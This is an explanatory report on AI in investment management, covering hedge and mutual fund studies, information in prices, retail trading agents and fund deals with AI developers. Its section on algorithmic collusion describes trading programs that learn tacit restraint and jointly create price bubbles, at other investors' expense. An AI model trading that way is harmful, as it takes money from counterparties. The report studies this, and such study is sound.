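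The estimated gain also changed between versions of the study. An early abstract of *Generative AI and Asset Management* put it at 3% to 5% a year, the May 2025 draft at 1.8% to 3.5%, and the version published in the *Review of Financial Studies* at 2% to 4%, which appears to be the May estimate rounded. In the early abstract, the researchers said that ChatGPT outages helped to identify the effect, but they later described this evidence as weak. The apparent benefit was smaller in quarters with more outages under some adjustments for risk but not others, and about 80% of the surveyed funds had noticed little or no effect from outages on their work.

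### Funds that describe themselves as AI-driven

Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, used funds' own descriptions to identify which ones were AI-driven. *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), describes their method. They used a language model to sort more than 116,000 disclosures by investment advisers, because many firms mention AI only as a risk or use it for office work. They also classified the strategy descriptions of 7,896 US hedge funds from 2005 to 2024. They counted a fund as AI-driven only if its description explicitly mentioned AI techniques for predicting prices and generating trading signals.

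Before 2017, AI-driven hedge funds beat other hedge funds by about 50 basis points a month, or roughly 6% a year. After that, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over the whole period, the monthly advantage shrank by about 6 basis points a year. Funds that had adopted AI early also lost their advantage, so the arrival of weaker imitators doesn't fully explain the decline.

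To check whether the firms that launched AI-driven funds were simply better at investing, Chen and his co-authors compared those funds with sibling funds, meaning others run by the same adviser. The AI-driven funds did better by about 35 basis points a month. Siblings share an owner, and often data and technology, so this result makes it more likely that the AI strategies themselves earned the difference. But the figure is an average over the whole sample, so it doesn't show whether any of the advantage over siblings lasted after 2017.

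AI-driven funds were also a very small group, making up about 2.7% of the hedge funds in the sample in 2023 and managing about $12 billion in 2024. Even if they had still been earning an extra 50 basis points a month, this would have come to about $720 million a year, compared with the $15 billion that Citadel Securities took in over nine months of 2026. Because there were so few funds, their advantage could still be modestly positive even though it was indistinguishable from zero. There was no evidence that investors put more money into funds for mentioning AI unless those funds also had good returns.

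### Why the two studies differ

One study finds that hedge funds began to gain from AI in 2022, while the other, which measures something different, finds that AI-driven hedge funds had stopped outperforming by 2017.

| | Sheng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of AI use | Trades that fit ChatGPT's scores | A strategy description that names AI techniques |
| Proportion of hedge funds | Nearly 60% in 2024 | 2.7% in 2023 |
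| Kind of AI | Language models that read earnings calls | Mostly models that predict prices |
| Typical investments | US shares | Easily traded assets, mostly in strategies based on the wider economy |
| Returns | Calculated from reported US shares | Performance of the whole fund |
| Advantage | 2% to 4% a year from mid-2022 | About 6% a year before 2017 |

A fund whose analysts use ChatGPT to read transcripts would count as a user in the first study but would probably be in the comparison group in the second, because its strategy description need not mention AI. The comparison group may have included many funds that used AI even before ChatGPT. A 2018 BarclayHedge survey, which Sheng and colleagues cite, found that more than half of hedge fund managers already used AI or machine learning in their strategies. If ordinary funds adopted the same methods without disclosing it, AI-driven funds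 would have lost their lead even if the methods still worked.

The type of AI matters too. A model for finding patterns in currency or bond prices could have lost its advantage by 2017 without affecting the value of a new tool for reading company transcripts in 2022. The disappearance of the wider spreads by 2024 suggests that the gain from that tool may also be shrinking now. But Sheng and colleagues had only nine quarters of returns after mid-2022 and did not report whether the gain faded during that time.

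In *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025) trained a neural network to predict share returns from financial data, 697 million news articles, over two million company filings and 261,179 earnings call transcripts. They then measured how far each US share mutual fund departed from its benchmark index in the direction of the predictions. From 2002 to 2022, the tenth of funds that followed the predictions most closely beat the tenth that followed them least by 2.4% to 3.0% a year after adjusting for risk. The relationship was stronger after 2010, and small funds were good at following the predictions.

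Here, mutual funds gain, small ones keep up, and the advantage shows no sign of fading. However, the measure has a problem similar to the one with ChatGPT's scores, because a manager who picks good shares by visiting factories will often agree with a good forecasting model. Hu, Rohrer and Zhang found that funds whose parent companies employed more people with AI skills agreed with the network more often, as did a few funds that advertised their use of AI. But once they controlled for agreement with the network, the number of AI staff no longer predicted returns. They infer that many of those staff do not work on investment. Another possibility is that the funds earned their returns by holding the right shares, however they chose them.

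The studies' different definitions can explain much of the conflict between them, but nobody has applied all three measures to the same funds over the same years. It is unclear why AI-driven funds had no measurable advantage after 2017 while mutual funds that agreed with a machine-learning model did increasingly well. It is also unclear whether hedge funds' gains from language models have lasted beyond September 2024.

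### Do AI-driven funds trade alike?

If many funds use similar AI, they might make the same trades, which would shrink their profits and could make a market fall steeper. Chen and his co-authors tested this by measuring how closely the returns of funds within the same strategy category moved together. A correlation of 1 means two funds' returns rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.021 among pairs of AI-driven hedge funds and 0.124 among pairs of other funds, according to NBER. The University of Melbourne's *AI-driven investing* concludes that AI-driven funds did not lose their advantage by copying one another.

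This finding deserves some caution because it reversed between versions of the paper. In August 2025, the abstract of *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2025) reported that AI-driven funds moved more alike than others. Chen and colleagues reported the opposite in their May 2026 revision.

Researchers at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's banking regulator, found that among funds investing mainly in shares, those using AI traded more alike than those without it. In *Implications of AI Usage for Financial Stability*, Leung, Wong and Lu (2025) identified AI-driven funds by using ChatGPT to search prospectuses for AI in investment decisions and Claude to check the answers. They compared 2,698 of these funds with 2,374 similar funds without AI from January 2022 to June 2024. When other AI-driven funds together increased their holdings of an asset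 by 10%, an AI-driven fund typically increased its own by about 1.8%. The corresponding figure among funds without AI was 1.4%.

How similarly the funds traded depended on what they used AI for. Funds that used it to estimate what assets were worth tended to trade in the same direction, by about 2% for every 10% the others traded. Funds that used it to gauge the market's mood also tended to trade in the same direction, by about 1.3%. But funds in either group tended to trade slightly against funds that used AI for something else.

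When markets were under stress, funds that estimated value bought slightly more of their risky assets, while funds that followed the market's mood cut theirs by about a tenth. The first group may therefore have steadied prices slightly, and the second may have pushed them down further. Leung and colleagues warn that prospectuses can be inaccurate and that people may still have made many of the decisions.

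The Hong Kong and US results don't necessarily conflict. One study measures trades in individual assets and the other measures returns on whole portfolios. Portfolio returns can differ a great deal even when the funds buy some of the same shares. The hedge funds also traded across many markets, so their models' predictions could differ more. As in Dridi and Germain's model, these differences help the funds keep their profits.

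### More attention to the next few quarters

AI may also change what professional investors try to find out. In *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, Huang and You studied US mutual funds from 2010 to 2023. They used language models to search managers' biographies for AI training or experience, and counted a fund as AI-driven from the quarter its first manager with that background arrived.

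Annual turnover at these funds rose from about 60% of the portfolio to 81%, while turnover at similar funds without AI did not change significantly. If a turnover of 100% means replacing the whole portfolio once a year, the average holding period fell from about 20 months to 15.

After a fund adopted AI, its trades predicted changes in companies' earnings more accurately one to four quarters ahead, but less accurately nine to twelve quarters ahead. The funds had apparently learned more about companies' short-term prospects and less about their long-term ones.

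Huang and You give two reasons why using machine learning for short forecasts might be profitable. Machine learning needs many examples, and short forecasts provide far more of them. Thirty years of accounts contain 120 quarters but only ten separate three-year periods. Short forecasts also pay off sooner. An investor who correctly predicts next quarter's earnings can take a profit within weeks, but one who predicts earnings three years ahead must wait and hope nothing else moves the share price in the meantime.

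Any new manager may change a portfolio, whatever their training, which could account for some of the extra turnover. There is less reason to expect new managers in general to lose interest in the long term. Huang and You found the same shift when they looked only at shares that a fund had owned both before and after adopting AI, so buying different companies does not fully explain it. The shift also grew stronger after the invention of the transformer in 2017 and the arrival of satellite data on particular companies, both of which made AI more useful to investors. They cite related research by Dessaint and colleagues, which found that stock analysts' long-term forecasts became less informative once alternative data were available.

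Share prices changed in the same direction as the trades. At companies where AI-driven funds owned more of the shares, prices predicted near-term earnings better and long-term earnings worse. To reduce the risk that these funds had chosen companies whose prices already behaved this way, the researchers looked at cases in which an existing shareholder adopted AI. The companies in which it already held shares showed the same change compared with similar companies that had no AI-driven shareholders.

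AI-driven funds' apparent focus on short-term results may affect how companies invest. Managers often invest more when their company's shares are highly valued relative to its assets, partly because the price can contain information they lack. Huang and You found that investment followed share prices less closely at companies with more AI-driven shareholders. A company deciding whether to build a factory that will take five years to pay for itself learns little from a price that mainly reflects the next two quarters. In Hirshleifer's terms, AI-driven funds may have been spending more on foreknowledge of results that companies would soon publish anyway, and less on information that could improve such decisions.

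The study does not show that these companies invested badly. If prices have become a poorer guide to the long term, managers may be right to pay less attention to them. Most of the data come from before ChatGPT, when AI in investment mainly meant finding statistical patterns in large sets of numbers. Language models can analyze text about a company's patents, competitors and management, which matter more over several years, but Huang and You describe their value for long-term forecasting as largely untested.

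## What happens to prices as more traders use AI

At companies with AI-driven shareholders, prices became better at predicting near-term earnings but worse at predicting long-term ones. Shimao describes another trade-off, in which the spread of better AI can make prices more useful to investors who cannot analyse public records well, while causing prices to reveal fewer new facts.

### Less weight on private clues

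In Shimao's model, every investor sees the same public record of past prices, payouts and economic statistics, but some have software that extracts more from it. Each investor also has an imperfect private clue about what an asset will pay, such as an impression from a visit to a supplier. Investors decide how many shares they want at each price, and the price settles where total demand equals supply. Random changes in supply keep the price from revealing everyone's clues exactly, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

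How much private information reaches the price depends on how many more shares an investor wants when the clue is one unit better:

response to the clue = β / (γ × v)

Here β is how much the clue changes the investor's forecast, γ is the investor's risk aversion, and v is the remaining uncertainty (variance) in the forecast. Better software lowers β, which weakens the investor's response to the clue, because the investor can now learn more from the public record and the clue adds less. It also lowers v, which strengthens the response, because an investor who is surer of a forecast takes larger positions.

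Shimao gives an example in which γ and the model's other constants equal 1. If P is the uncertainty about the asset's prospects left after the investor uses the public record and the price, then β = P/(P + 1) and v = 1 + P/(P + 1). Suppose better software cuts P from 1 to ¼. β falls from ½ to ⅕, v falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and the response, β/v, halves from ⅓ to ⅙. The same good impression of the supplier now leads to a purchase half as large. If everyone upgrades, the price reveals their clues with a quarter of the earlier precision, because precision depends on the square of the response.

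Shimao proves that the fall in β outweighs the fall in v when the clue concerns the same thing that drives the payoff and the software gives the clue the same weight in all circumstances. The proof covers only the first round of trading after the upgrade. Shimao also constructs a counterexample in which better software weighs clues differently in ordinary and unusual times, and prices reveal more private information on average.

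Shimao calculated how the effect changes over time in a larger artificial market. In this market, 55% of investors switched from software that used only the latest statistics to software that also used public records from the previous three periods. The precision with which prices revealed private clues fell immediately from 2.47 to 2.26, then to 2.07 after all investors had retrained their software on the new prices, a total drop of 16%. Most of the later drop came from retraining by investors who had not upgraded. Precision fell to 1.99 when only they retrained, but rose slightly to 2.27 when only the upgraded group did.

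### Two kinds of information in one price

A price that contains fewer private clues can still teach some people more than before. When advanced software finds a pattern in public reports and its owner trades on it, part of the finding becomes visible in the price. Someone with basic software can learn from that price without doing the analysis. Shimao separates the two kinds of information with an identity:

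I(θ; p | F) = I(θ; p | U) + [I(θ; U | F) − I(θ; U | F, p)]

θ is the economic condition that investors want to know, and p is the price. F is what basic software can extract from the public record, and U is what advanced software can extract from it, including everything in F. I(θ; p | F) measures how much seeing the price reduces uncertainty about θ for someone who already has F.

The first term on the right is what the price adds even for someone with advanced software, namely facts from outside the public record. The bracket compares the value of advanced analysis before and after seeing the price. If seeing the price makes advanced analysis less valuable, the price must already contain some of the results of that analysis.

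In the artificial market, measured in nats (a unit of information based on natural logarithms), the amounts changed as follows.

| | Before the upgrade | After upgrade and retraining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the price tells a limited observer | 0.357 | 0.484 | +36% |
| Part that is new even to an advanced observer | 0.178 | 0.154 | −13% |
| Part that passes on public analysis | 0.179 | 0.329 | +84% |

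Seeing the price reduced the limited observer's uncertainty by 51% before the upgrade and by 62% afterwards. It reduced the advanced observer's uncertainty by 30% before and 27% afterwards.

### What another upgrade is worth

If prices pass on the results of advanced analysis, investors have less reason to pay for doing it themselves. In the version of the model with normally distributed signals and correct forecasts,

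value of an upgrade = (1/γ) × I(payoff; extra public analysis | price, private clue, basic analysis)

The upgrade's value to an investor comes only from information they can't already get from the price and their own clue. In the artificial market, this value fell by 56% for a single small investor, from 0.0233 to 0.0102 in the model's units of money, before subtracting the cost of computing.

Shimao repeated the calculation with 180 different sets of assumptions. Thirty-three produced no usable equilibrium. In the other 147, limited observers always learned more from prices, advanced observers learned less that was new to them, and upgrading became less valuable. The mathematical proof that all three happen together covers only a simple market in which a small proportion of investors have upgraded.

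Real software has to learn from limited data, so Shimao also simulated markets in which neural networks made the forecasts. The small network had 200 adjustable numbers and the large one 4,260, so both were tiny compared with a language model. As the share of the first group using the large network rose from zero to 100%, seeing the price became 12.4% more helpful to an observer with the small network and 6.8% less helpful to one with the large network. The benefit of upgrading from the small network to the large one fell by 44%, from 0.0213 to 0.0119. The changes went in the same direction in all three training runs, but three runs are few, and the networks had not settled into a stable pattern.

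### Evidence from outside the simulations

Shimao looked for similar effects in historical US data. Two statistical models forecast companies' quarterly earnings relative to analysts' forecasts. One used a short history and simple patterns, and the other used longer histories and more complex patterns. Shimao then gave both models the company's current share price, market value and latest monthly return. Over 58,807 company-quarters that neither model had trained on, this information reduced the squared forecast error by 0.60% for the simple model and 0.14% for the complex one. The market data helped the weaker forecaster more, but the improvement was small for both. The test doesn't show that AI traders had put the information into prices.

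Another test compared two language models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. Both received the same anonymous financial data for 50 company-quarters and an invented private estimate of the next earnings surprise. Shimao changed only the estimate and measured how far each model's forecast moved. When the data included past share returns, the newer model's forecasts moved about 6% less than the older one's, nearly twice the gap without the returns. This fits the prediction that a better analyst of public data relies less on private information. But neither model was trading, and GPT-6.1 Sol may have given the estimate less weight because it had no source.

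Nobody has yet observed this mechanism reducing the value of an upgrade in a real market. The fading advantage of AI-driven hedge funds is consistent with it but has several other possible explanations.

### Learning from a price and trading at it

Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, but details scattered through its public reports imply that the shares are worth $46. Funds with good software sell, and the price drops to $47. A bank deciding whether to lend to the company now has a better idea of its condition, without having read the reports. A saver who was about to buy at $50 also benefits by paying $3 less.

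But the saver who bought from the funds at $50 has lost $4 a share, and one who buys at $47 still pays $1 too much. People without AI can therefore learn from informed trading and still lose whenever they trade against someone better informed. Someone who must sell to repair a roof still pays for adverse selection through the spread.

Shimao's results show that a passive observer can make more accurate estimates, but not that investors without advanced AI end up richer. That also depends on their trading losses and on how much everybody spends on computing.

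### When an upgrade would keep its value

AI analysis loses value as more traders use it only if rivals can find the same information. If a fund uses AI to analyse satellite images that nobody else has, rivals' trades cannot move the price to reflect what it finds. The same is true if a fund's secret model finds patterns in public reports that other models miss.

Speed is another exception. In Shimao's model, all investors trade at the same moment and can take the price into account. But a fund that interprets a filing ten seconds before its rivals can trade before the price reflects anyone's analysis. An upgrade that makes a fund the fastest reader could therefore stay valuable even if every rival's software is equally accurate.

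Advanced analysis can also help an investor interpret the price. Suppose a share rises 3%. An investor whose software can trace 2 percentage points of the rise to public records can infer that the remaining point may reflect somebody's private news. An investor without the software can't separate the two. In such cases the bracket in Shimao's identity can be negative, and the price makes advanced analysis more valuable.

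Where the value of the upgrade falls, it starts from a different level for each investor. The formula divides by γ, so a fund willing to bear ten times as much risk gains ten times as much from the same upgrade. In the artificial market, such a fund would still value the upgrade at about 0.102 after everyone in the first group had adopted it, more than four times what the small investor would have gained at the start. Prices that reflect cheap public analysis could therefore discourage small investors from upgrading while large funds continue.

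### Programs that learn not to compete

The investors in Shimao's model are too small to influence the price, so none of them gains by trading less. A few large traders might gain by doing so. In Kyle's model, traders with the same knowledge lose most of their profit by competing. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading programs could learn to avoid this loss without agreeing or communicating.

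Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth $2 more than expected, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by 10 cents. If they compete, each buys 6,667 shares and earns $4,444. If each buys only 5,000, each earns $5,000, or 12.5% more. But either could then earn more at the other's expense by buying extra shares, so such restraint usually breaks down.

Dou and colleagues simulated a repeated version of this situation with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Each program sees the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, then chooses one of 15 order sizes. It keeps a table with a score for every order size in every situation, 46,500 scores in all. After each trade it updates one of them:

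new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

The programs mostly choose orders at random at first, then increasingly choose the order with the highest score. They trade against uninformed traders who buy and sell at random, other investors who respond to the price but not to news, and a market maker that sets prices using past data. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment and ran each one until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

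When there was little random trading, the two programs' profits were about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel, or about 10% higher than under competition. The researchers then forced one program to place a larger order for a single period. It earned more and the other lost money. In the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual, so the gain from breaking the pattern did not last. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit disappeared.

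With a lot of random trading, the programs also placed small orders, but for a different reason. A large order that meets unlucky price movements gets a very low score, so the program stops trying it and never corrects the score. If a large order is lucky, the program repeats it until the score becomes accurate. The programs therefore tend to stop placing large orders. Neither program reacts when the other trades more, but both benefit from making the same mistake.

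In both cases, prices reflected less of what the programs knew, and other people's orders moved prices more. In the simulation with little random trading, the programs together earned about 108 units per period from investors who did not respond to news. Roughly 10 of these units came from the lack of competition and the rest from knowing the asset's value. The extra profit generally shrank as the number of programs grew from two to nine.

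### Would this happen in a real market?

The study's simulations needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods, which is about three to 8,500 years at one trade per second during US market hours. In a conference discussion of the study, Yang (2025) asked whether real traders would train their programs for that long. Yang also noted that market conditions would change during training and that there may not be enough real data.

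Dou and colleagues reply that funds often train programs in artificial markets before using them. This allows long training, but a fund that trains alone must guess how its rivals' programs behave. Newer methods may need much less time. Frick (2026) found in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that programs setting product prices could learn to collude within 50,000 periods, or about 14 hours at one decision per second. In 36% of the simulations, the programs reacted to a price cut strongly enough to make it unprofitable. But demand in Frick's market is steady and predictable, while share prices often move randomly.

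Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, which the study rules out. The objection is strongest for the programs that merely avoid large orders because of a mistake in learning. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research might not count this as collusion, but the label does not change the price for an investor on the other side of the trade.

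The greater weakness is the lack of evidence from actual trading. Goldstein (2026) told a European Central Bank forum that data limitations make such evidence hard to obtain. He also presented newer simulations in which more advanced programs learned to create price bubbles together and then sell. But he said early theoretical work suggests that people may still have an advantage over AI traders in many cases.

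### When many models make the same mistake

Traders can also move an asset's price away from its value without gaining from doing so. *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (2026), a report from CFA Institute, the professional association for investment analysts, argues that prices increasingly reflect whichever interpretation the dominant algorithms produce. If many institutions rely on similar models, they may crowd into the same trades and try to leave them at the same time.

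Cheap analysis adds to the problem by making it easy to find patterns that are not real. If software tests 10,000 worthless trading rules and each has a 1% chance of looking profitable by luck, about 100 will pass the test. If many funds find the same false rule and use it to choose shares, their buying will raise the price and make the rule seem correct. Later models may then learn the rule from the new data. CFA Institute concludes that checking whether a signal is real may become a more valuable skill than finding one.

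As with retail investors, funds' mistakes partly cancel out only if they differ. Suppose 100 funds each estimate a share's value with a typical error of $2. If their errors are independent, the average estimate is typically wrong by only 20 cents. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3 because the funds use similar models, the average is typically wrong by about $1.11, and adding thousands more funds would barely improve it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the general point that a market can cope with naive traders if their errors are independent but can fail if they make the same errors.

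Competition may push traders towards the same model. In *Discussion*, a commentary on Lopez-Lira and Tang's study of headlines, Dou argues that everyone will choose the most powerful language model and the most informative public data, and so will misread the same news. But traders also have a reason to differ, since a fund that recognises a shared mistake can profit by trading against it. Studies from Hong Kong and the United States have reached different conclusions about whether AI-driven funds trade alike.

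CFA Institute recommends using a greater variety of models and testing how they perform under stress. Variety may not be enough, however. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, placed 15 language models in a simple artificial market, six traders at a time. In each of 50 periods, the models forecast the next price, and their forecasts determined the current one:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

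The asset pays 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so it is worth 60. If all six models forecast a price of 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 100, the price is about 98, so a shared forecast that is too high largely comes true.

Some models kept the price near 60 when they traded only with copies of themselves, while others produced bubbles in which it rose above 300. The same mixed group could keep the price near 60 in one run and produce repeated bubbles in another, sometimes when only a minority of its models tended to cause bubbles. Advanced models that normally forecast a price near 60 began to follow the trend when others did, which earned them more but could make prices more volatile. The experiment rewarded accurate forecasts, not trading profits, so a model could earn more by predicting a bubble that the others were creating. A fund manager whose clients compare returns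 every quarter may have a similar incentive to follow a bubble.

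## Access to the strongest models and trading agents in 2026

The language models in the bubble experiment traded a single asset in an artificial market. By late 2026, private investors were letting similar models trade real shares and options for them. Engineers from AI companies were working alongside staff at large funds, and the AI companies restricted some models to internal use.

### Trading programs built at home

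凤凰网's *散户的外挂来了？* (2026), a Chinese article based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes Joel Rieger, a 50-year-old in Los Angeles. He spent more than a year of evenings and weekends writing a program to trade options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. The program did little better than an index fund, so he gave up. When he tried again with Anthropic's model Claude, he made substantial progress in about an hour. He has since left his job in software sales to manage his own money, with about 5% of it in the AI-assisted strategy.

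In 2025 Rieger let the program trade a small amount by itself, and it lost 25%. He blames bad volatility data and his own mistakes in training the model. A new strategy had gained about 14% in 2026 by early August, more than the market. Rieger says he has recovered his first loss, but that would have taken a 33% gain on the same money, so he presumably had more invested the second time.

Arnold Huamanchauca, a computer security analyst in South Carolina, connected a program built by Claude to his brokerage account. It places orders while he is at work and made him about $3,000 in one month. Whether that is a good result depends on how much he put at risk. Some options strategies also earn small, steady gains for months and then lose them all in a bad week.

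People whose programs lost everything have less reason to talk to reporters, so such cases probably make the method look better than it is. Carlin and colleagues ran a fairer test of chatbots' share recommendations and found no statistically significant abnormal returns, even when the chatbots actively managed the portfolios.

AI has made trading programs much cheaper to write, but not to supervise. Alicia Vidler, a researcher with more than 20 years in quantitative trading, told Bloomberg that large firms spend years developing controls for their automated systems. Even so, the market maker Knight Capital lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 when its system malfunctioned. Rieger checks his program's logs and data every day because the AI's wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones.

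### Agents supplied by a broker

An AI agent is a language model that uses other software to carry out tasks with many steps. In May 2026, the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents to a special trading account (Robinhood, 2026). ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all work with it, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. A customer can ask the agent why a share has risen, or tell it to buy $100 of the share whenever the price falls by 2% in a day. The agent can place orders only in the special account, but it can read the holdings, balances and order history in all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

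In September Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside its own app, which need no technical setup. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of the broker's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week. Robinhood itself said only that eligible US customers would get them "soon". It also promised Loops, standing instructions that an agent repeats around the clock.

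In a demonstration that Roberts saw, customers could choose OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol, or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's more powerful GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable were not among the options. Customers who connect an outside agent can use any model their AI subscription includes, so those with the technical skill to do this may get a stronger one.

GPT-6 Luna is free until the end of 2026. For the other models, customers pay by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Robinhood's executives told Roberts that the cost would be negligible for most trades, but an agent that reads hundreds of company reports will cost more than one that buys $200 of Ford shares.

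Customers can also subscribe to data services from outside companies for $5 to $30 a month each. The nine services with published prices cost $103 a month together, or $1,236 a year. Like the cost of hedge funds' satellite data, these fees are fixed, so they take up a larger share of a small account.

| Money in the account | Yearly cost of one $10 service | Yearly cost of all nine |
|---|---|---|
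| $1,000 | 12% | 124% |
| $10,000 | 1.2% | 12.4% |
| $100,000 | 0.12% | 1.2% |

One of the $10 services will offer satellite images, but at that price they are unlikely to match the detailed car counts that hedge funds bought. A subscriber's rivals can also get the same images.

More than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for outside agents by September. Robinhood reports that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Roberts describes these uses as transactions, but they include looking up prices and balances, and most were probably not trades.

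Robinhood's agents need the customer's approval for each trade unless the customer turns off this requirement. Someone who wants an agent to trade overnight will have to turn it off, and then nobody checks the order before it reaches the market. According to the terms in Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the company does not supervise or audit the agents, and customers bear all losses. Roberts considers it unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong.

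Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, describes the agents as "tools once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms". His company earns more when its customers trade more, whether or not they profit. *Robinhood's AI Agents Won't Help You Beat the Market* (2026), a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, points out that most people who actively trade individual shares lose money or do worse than the market. The investors who benefited from an AI assistant in Baldinger's study did so mainly by moving towards index funds, so they have little need for an agent that trades overnight.

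Other brokers may follow. eToro, Public and Coinbase already let customers connect outside agents.

### What large funds get from AI developers

Some large investors have worked with AI developers for years. The hedge fund Bridgewater has built tools with Claude since 2023, and the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund reported a 20% productivity gain from Claude, according to FinTech Global's *Anthropic unveils Claude’s new finance-focused platform* (2025). By May 2026 Anthropic was the dominant AI provider on Wall Street, according to Axios' *Anthropic deepens its ties to Wall Street* (2026). That month Anthropic released about ten ready-made agents for work such as analysing earnings and writing credit reports, The Next Web reported.

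In August 2026 Millennium, a hedge fund firm with more than 340 investment teams, announced that it was building a "digital risk analyst" with Anthropic's engineers. The program helps risk managers understand why the firm's risks change from day to day, and it retains information from earlier conversations. It runs on Millennium's proprietary data, according to FOW (2026). Anthropic says that the program logs its reasoning and that human experts must approve its decisions.

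ExodusPoint, a hedge fund with about $15 billion, made a similar agreement in September. It is adding Claude to Atlas, its internal AI platform, which more than 80% of its employees use every week. Hedgeweek's *ExodusPoint partners with Anthropic* reports that Claude's programming tool was already saving the operations team about four analyst hours a day, which is half of one person's working day and too little to have much effect on the fund's returns.

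It is not clear that these funds get better models than other customers. ExodusPoint chose Claude after comparing the leading models, which any large customer could do. Millennium may get earlier access, because its agreement includes testing Anthropic's "latest frontier models" on some of the fund's most complex work, according to now財經's *對沖基金Millennium夥Anthropic開發AI風險分析工具*. However, "latest" could mean models that Anthropic has just put on sale or ones it has not released yet. In December 2026 Millennium also expanded its use of ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming agent Codex. OpenAI (2026) describes this as part of Millennium's commitment to "leading commercial AI tools", which suggests that the fund uses ordinary products with extra help from engineers.

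The clear advantage is therefore engineering help and a connection to the fund's own data. A private investor can ask the same model why a share has fallen, but Millennium's version can also draw on what its teams hold and how their risks have changed, which outsiders cannot look up.

### Data and capital, or judgement

Quantitative (quant) funds trade on statistical models. JP Morgan Asset Management wrote in late 2026 that AI-assisted programming and rented computing had made it easier for new managers to start one. Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* presents the opposing view, mostly from people at established firms.

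Amadeo Alentorn, who runs a $30 billion quantitative share business at Jupiter Asset Management, argues that a simple model is now easy to build but that staying at the cutting edge still takes a great deal of data, infrastructure and money. Jupiter has collected data live for 20 years, so when it tests a strategy on the past it knows which figures were available on each day. It also has records of its own trades, which nobody can buy, and uses them to help estimate what tomorrow's trades will cost.

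Good records of trading costs can help one fund earn more than another from the same model. Suppose the model finds 100 shares that will each gain 15 basis points more than the market. Half of them cost 5 basis points to buy and sell, and the other half cost 25. A fund that can't tell which are which trades all 100 and makes nothing on average, while a fund with good records trades only the cheaper 50 and keeps 10 basis points on each.

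Chris Taylor, a partner at a London quantitative trading firm, adds that AI agents are poor at coming up with trading ideas because the text they learned from contains few examples of good research into profitable strategies and a huge number of bad ones. He finds the agents most useful for exploring and carrying out experienced researchers' ideas. The agents also produce many strategies that do well in tests on old data but much less well in live trading, even when researchers take the usual precautions.

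In CSQ's *AI Is Democratizing Wall Street. Judgment Is the New Edge*, Ishan Malik, a volatility trader at the broker BGC Group, is more optimistic about small firms. He used to see a wide gap between the systems at large banks and those at small funds, some of which had little more than a Bloomberg terminal and a spreadsheet. Good data are now fairly cheap, he writes, and one person with a language model can build much of what once took a team. Large banks can even fall behind because every new system has to pass through committees.

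Malik thinks judgement is now the scarce resource. In March 2020 he ran JP Morgan's trading in contracts on the VIX, an index of how much investors expect the US share market to move. The gap between those contracts and S&P 500 options grew far beyond its usual range. Funds that followed their models and bet on a return to normal had to pull out or went under. Malik says he based his own position on watching who needed protection and recognising that the world was shutting down.

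Both sides benefit if people accept their view. Alentorn and Taylor work for established firms, whose clients are less likely to leave if they believe newcomers can't compete. Malik has traded for nearly 20 years and is building his own analytics platform, so he benefits if people believe small teams can match a bank's tools and that experience explains the remaining differences in results.

The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Both think that models have become easy to build but that consistent profits are still hard to make. Much of their remaining disagreement may come from the markets they trade in. Malik trades a limited number of index contracts, for which data are widely sold, while a fund that trades thousands of shares every day depends much more on private records of trading costs. The finding that hedge funds gained from generative AI mainly if they were large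 or had staff with AI skills fits Alentorn's view better, although those staff also contribute judgement.

### Models that few people can use

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts. Selected organisations could use it to secure their software through a program called Project Glasswing. JPMorgan Chase was among the first (Kutler and Weldon, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos*). Other financial institutions pushed for access, and in June Anthropic raised the number of partners to about 200 (The Star, 2026, *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners*). The new partners came from more than 15 countries (Desmarais, 2026, *Anthropic expands access to Mythos despite warnings of mass cyberattacks*).

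The ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to attack software came from general progress in reasoning and software engineering, not from training specifically for that purpose, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK financial institutions*. A bank might therefore have found the model better at other work as well, perhaps including investment analysis.

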